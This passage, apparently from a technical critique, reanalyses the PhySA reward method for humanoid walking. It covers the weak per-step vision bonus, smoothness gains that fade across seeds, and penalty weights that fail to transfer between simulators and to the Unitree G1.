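to the return. The only thing in this formula that the robot can influence within an episode is $T$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an episode of 78 steps gains 2.7 points and one of 123 steps gains 3.5. Two gaits that last equally long gain exactly the same amount, even if one is graceful and the other is dreadful.

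A better gait may raise the next score, but PPO can't attribute the increase to the gait. Episodes in these experiments lasted roughly 100 steps, so about 2,000 of them fit between queries. They all received the same bonus per step, and a later change in the score applied equally to good and bad gaits.

If the average score falls below 5, the term becomes negative and slightly reduces the value of staying up. This may have affected an early trial with a higher weight of 0.8. The vision model gave scores near zero to a robot that was still learning not to fall, and the robot learned to sit. The team then reduced the weight whenever episodes were short.

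Removing the vision channel from the complete system made little measurable difference, and neither did raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.8 in a comparison with 30 pairs of runs. The same channel therefore seems unlikely to cause a 136% rise by itself. It can add at most 0.25 points per step, whereas Humanoid-v5's standard reward gives 5 points for staying upright. Some other difference between the runs, such as the missing physical correction, is a more plausible cause.

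To reward a gait, the score has to depend on what the robot did. Fu and colleagues suggest rating individual clips or making the reward depend on the robot's state. RDA and ERA-U avoid the problem by rating each finished policy and using that rating to choose between rewards. A longer clip would also help, because PhySA's 12 frames cover only 0.4 seconds, which is too short to compare a full swing of each leg at an ordinary walking pace.

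### PhySA's smoother motion

The main result in PhySA's abstract is a 59.5% reduction in joint acceleration compared with Prompt2Policy, an earlier system whose task reward PhySA reuses. That figure comes from a single training run, and most of the gain disappeared when the experiment was repeated with three seeds.

| Test | Runs | Change in joint acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Against Prompt2Policy, extended training | 1 | −59.5% |
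| Against Prompt2Policy, trained from scratch | 3 | −7.2% (p = 0.45) |
| Against PPO, Text2Reward and Eureka | 3 | −26% to −32% |
| Isaac Lab, same reward weights | 3 | −2.2% (p = 0.71) |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness term multiplied by 50 | 5 | −1.0% (p = 0.91) |
| Unitree G1, after a correction and tuning | 3 | −1.7% (not significant) |

The result in the third row is statistically significant, but PhySA's episodes in that comparison lasted only 74 steps, or 1.1 seconds, before the robot fell, compared with 116 to 186 steps for the other methods. Even in the extended run, PhySA's episodes averaged 1.9 seconds. These figures describe the first few footsteps of a walk, and the averages cover different parts of the movement when one policy falls sooner than another.

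The robot also became smoother in a way an engineer might not want. In a comparison with Prompt2Policy, its joint speeds fell by 35% while its torques rose by 6%. It concentrated movement in a few joints and held the others almost still. Fluent and stiff gaits can both produce low acceleration, and the metric doesn't distinguish them.

### Why penalty weights do not transfer

The physics time step can change the size of a penalty for the same robot and reward formula. Humanoid-v5 normally advances 0.015 seconds per control step, in five physics steps of 0.003 seconds. When Fu and colleagues retrained the policy with a physics step of one sixtieth of a second, its measured joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold. They attribute this to sharp contact forces, which the smaller steps average out.

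The sinking of feet into the simulated floor, described earlier, shows how large the effect can be. A foot coming down at 1 m/s can sink 3 millimetres during the small time step and 17 millimetres during the large one. If the floor pushes back in proportion to depth, the first push can be 5.6 times as strong in the large step. This is close to the measured increase, but the match may be partly luck, since the measurement averages a whole movement and the retrained policy also moved differently.

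The consequences are worse for a squared penalty, because five times the acceleration makes the penalty 25 times as large. In the earlier PhysHSI example, the penalty for one joint's acceleration would rise from 0.025 to 0.625 points per step. A penalty that barely affected training in one simulator could make standing still the best policy in another.

An engineer can compensate by measuring the average penalty $\bar c$ for the same policy in both simulators and setting

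$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}}\,\frac{\bar c_{\text{old}}}{\bar c_{\text{new}}}$$

This matches the average cost but, like any average, it can hide rare spikes.

When Fu and colleagues moved PhySA to Isaac Lab, another simulator, they made a similar adjustment, multiplying the smoothness term by 50 or 60, but the gain still did not appear. They attribute this to the difference in physics integration, but a simpler explanation, given the three-seed result in MuJoCo, may be that there was little gain to transfer.

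On the Unitree G1, the height threshold in the reward for staying upright also failed to carry over. It was set at 1.1 m, but the G1 stands at only 0.793 m. The robot therefore lost 10 points on every step however well it stood, so it could reduce its losses by falling as soon as possible. Lowering the threshold to 0.61 m fixed the bonus, but a search over 38 settings still found no reliable improvement in smoothness. The G1 test changed both the robot and the simulator, so their effects can't be separated.
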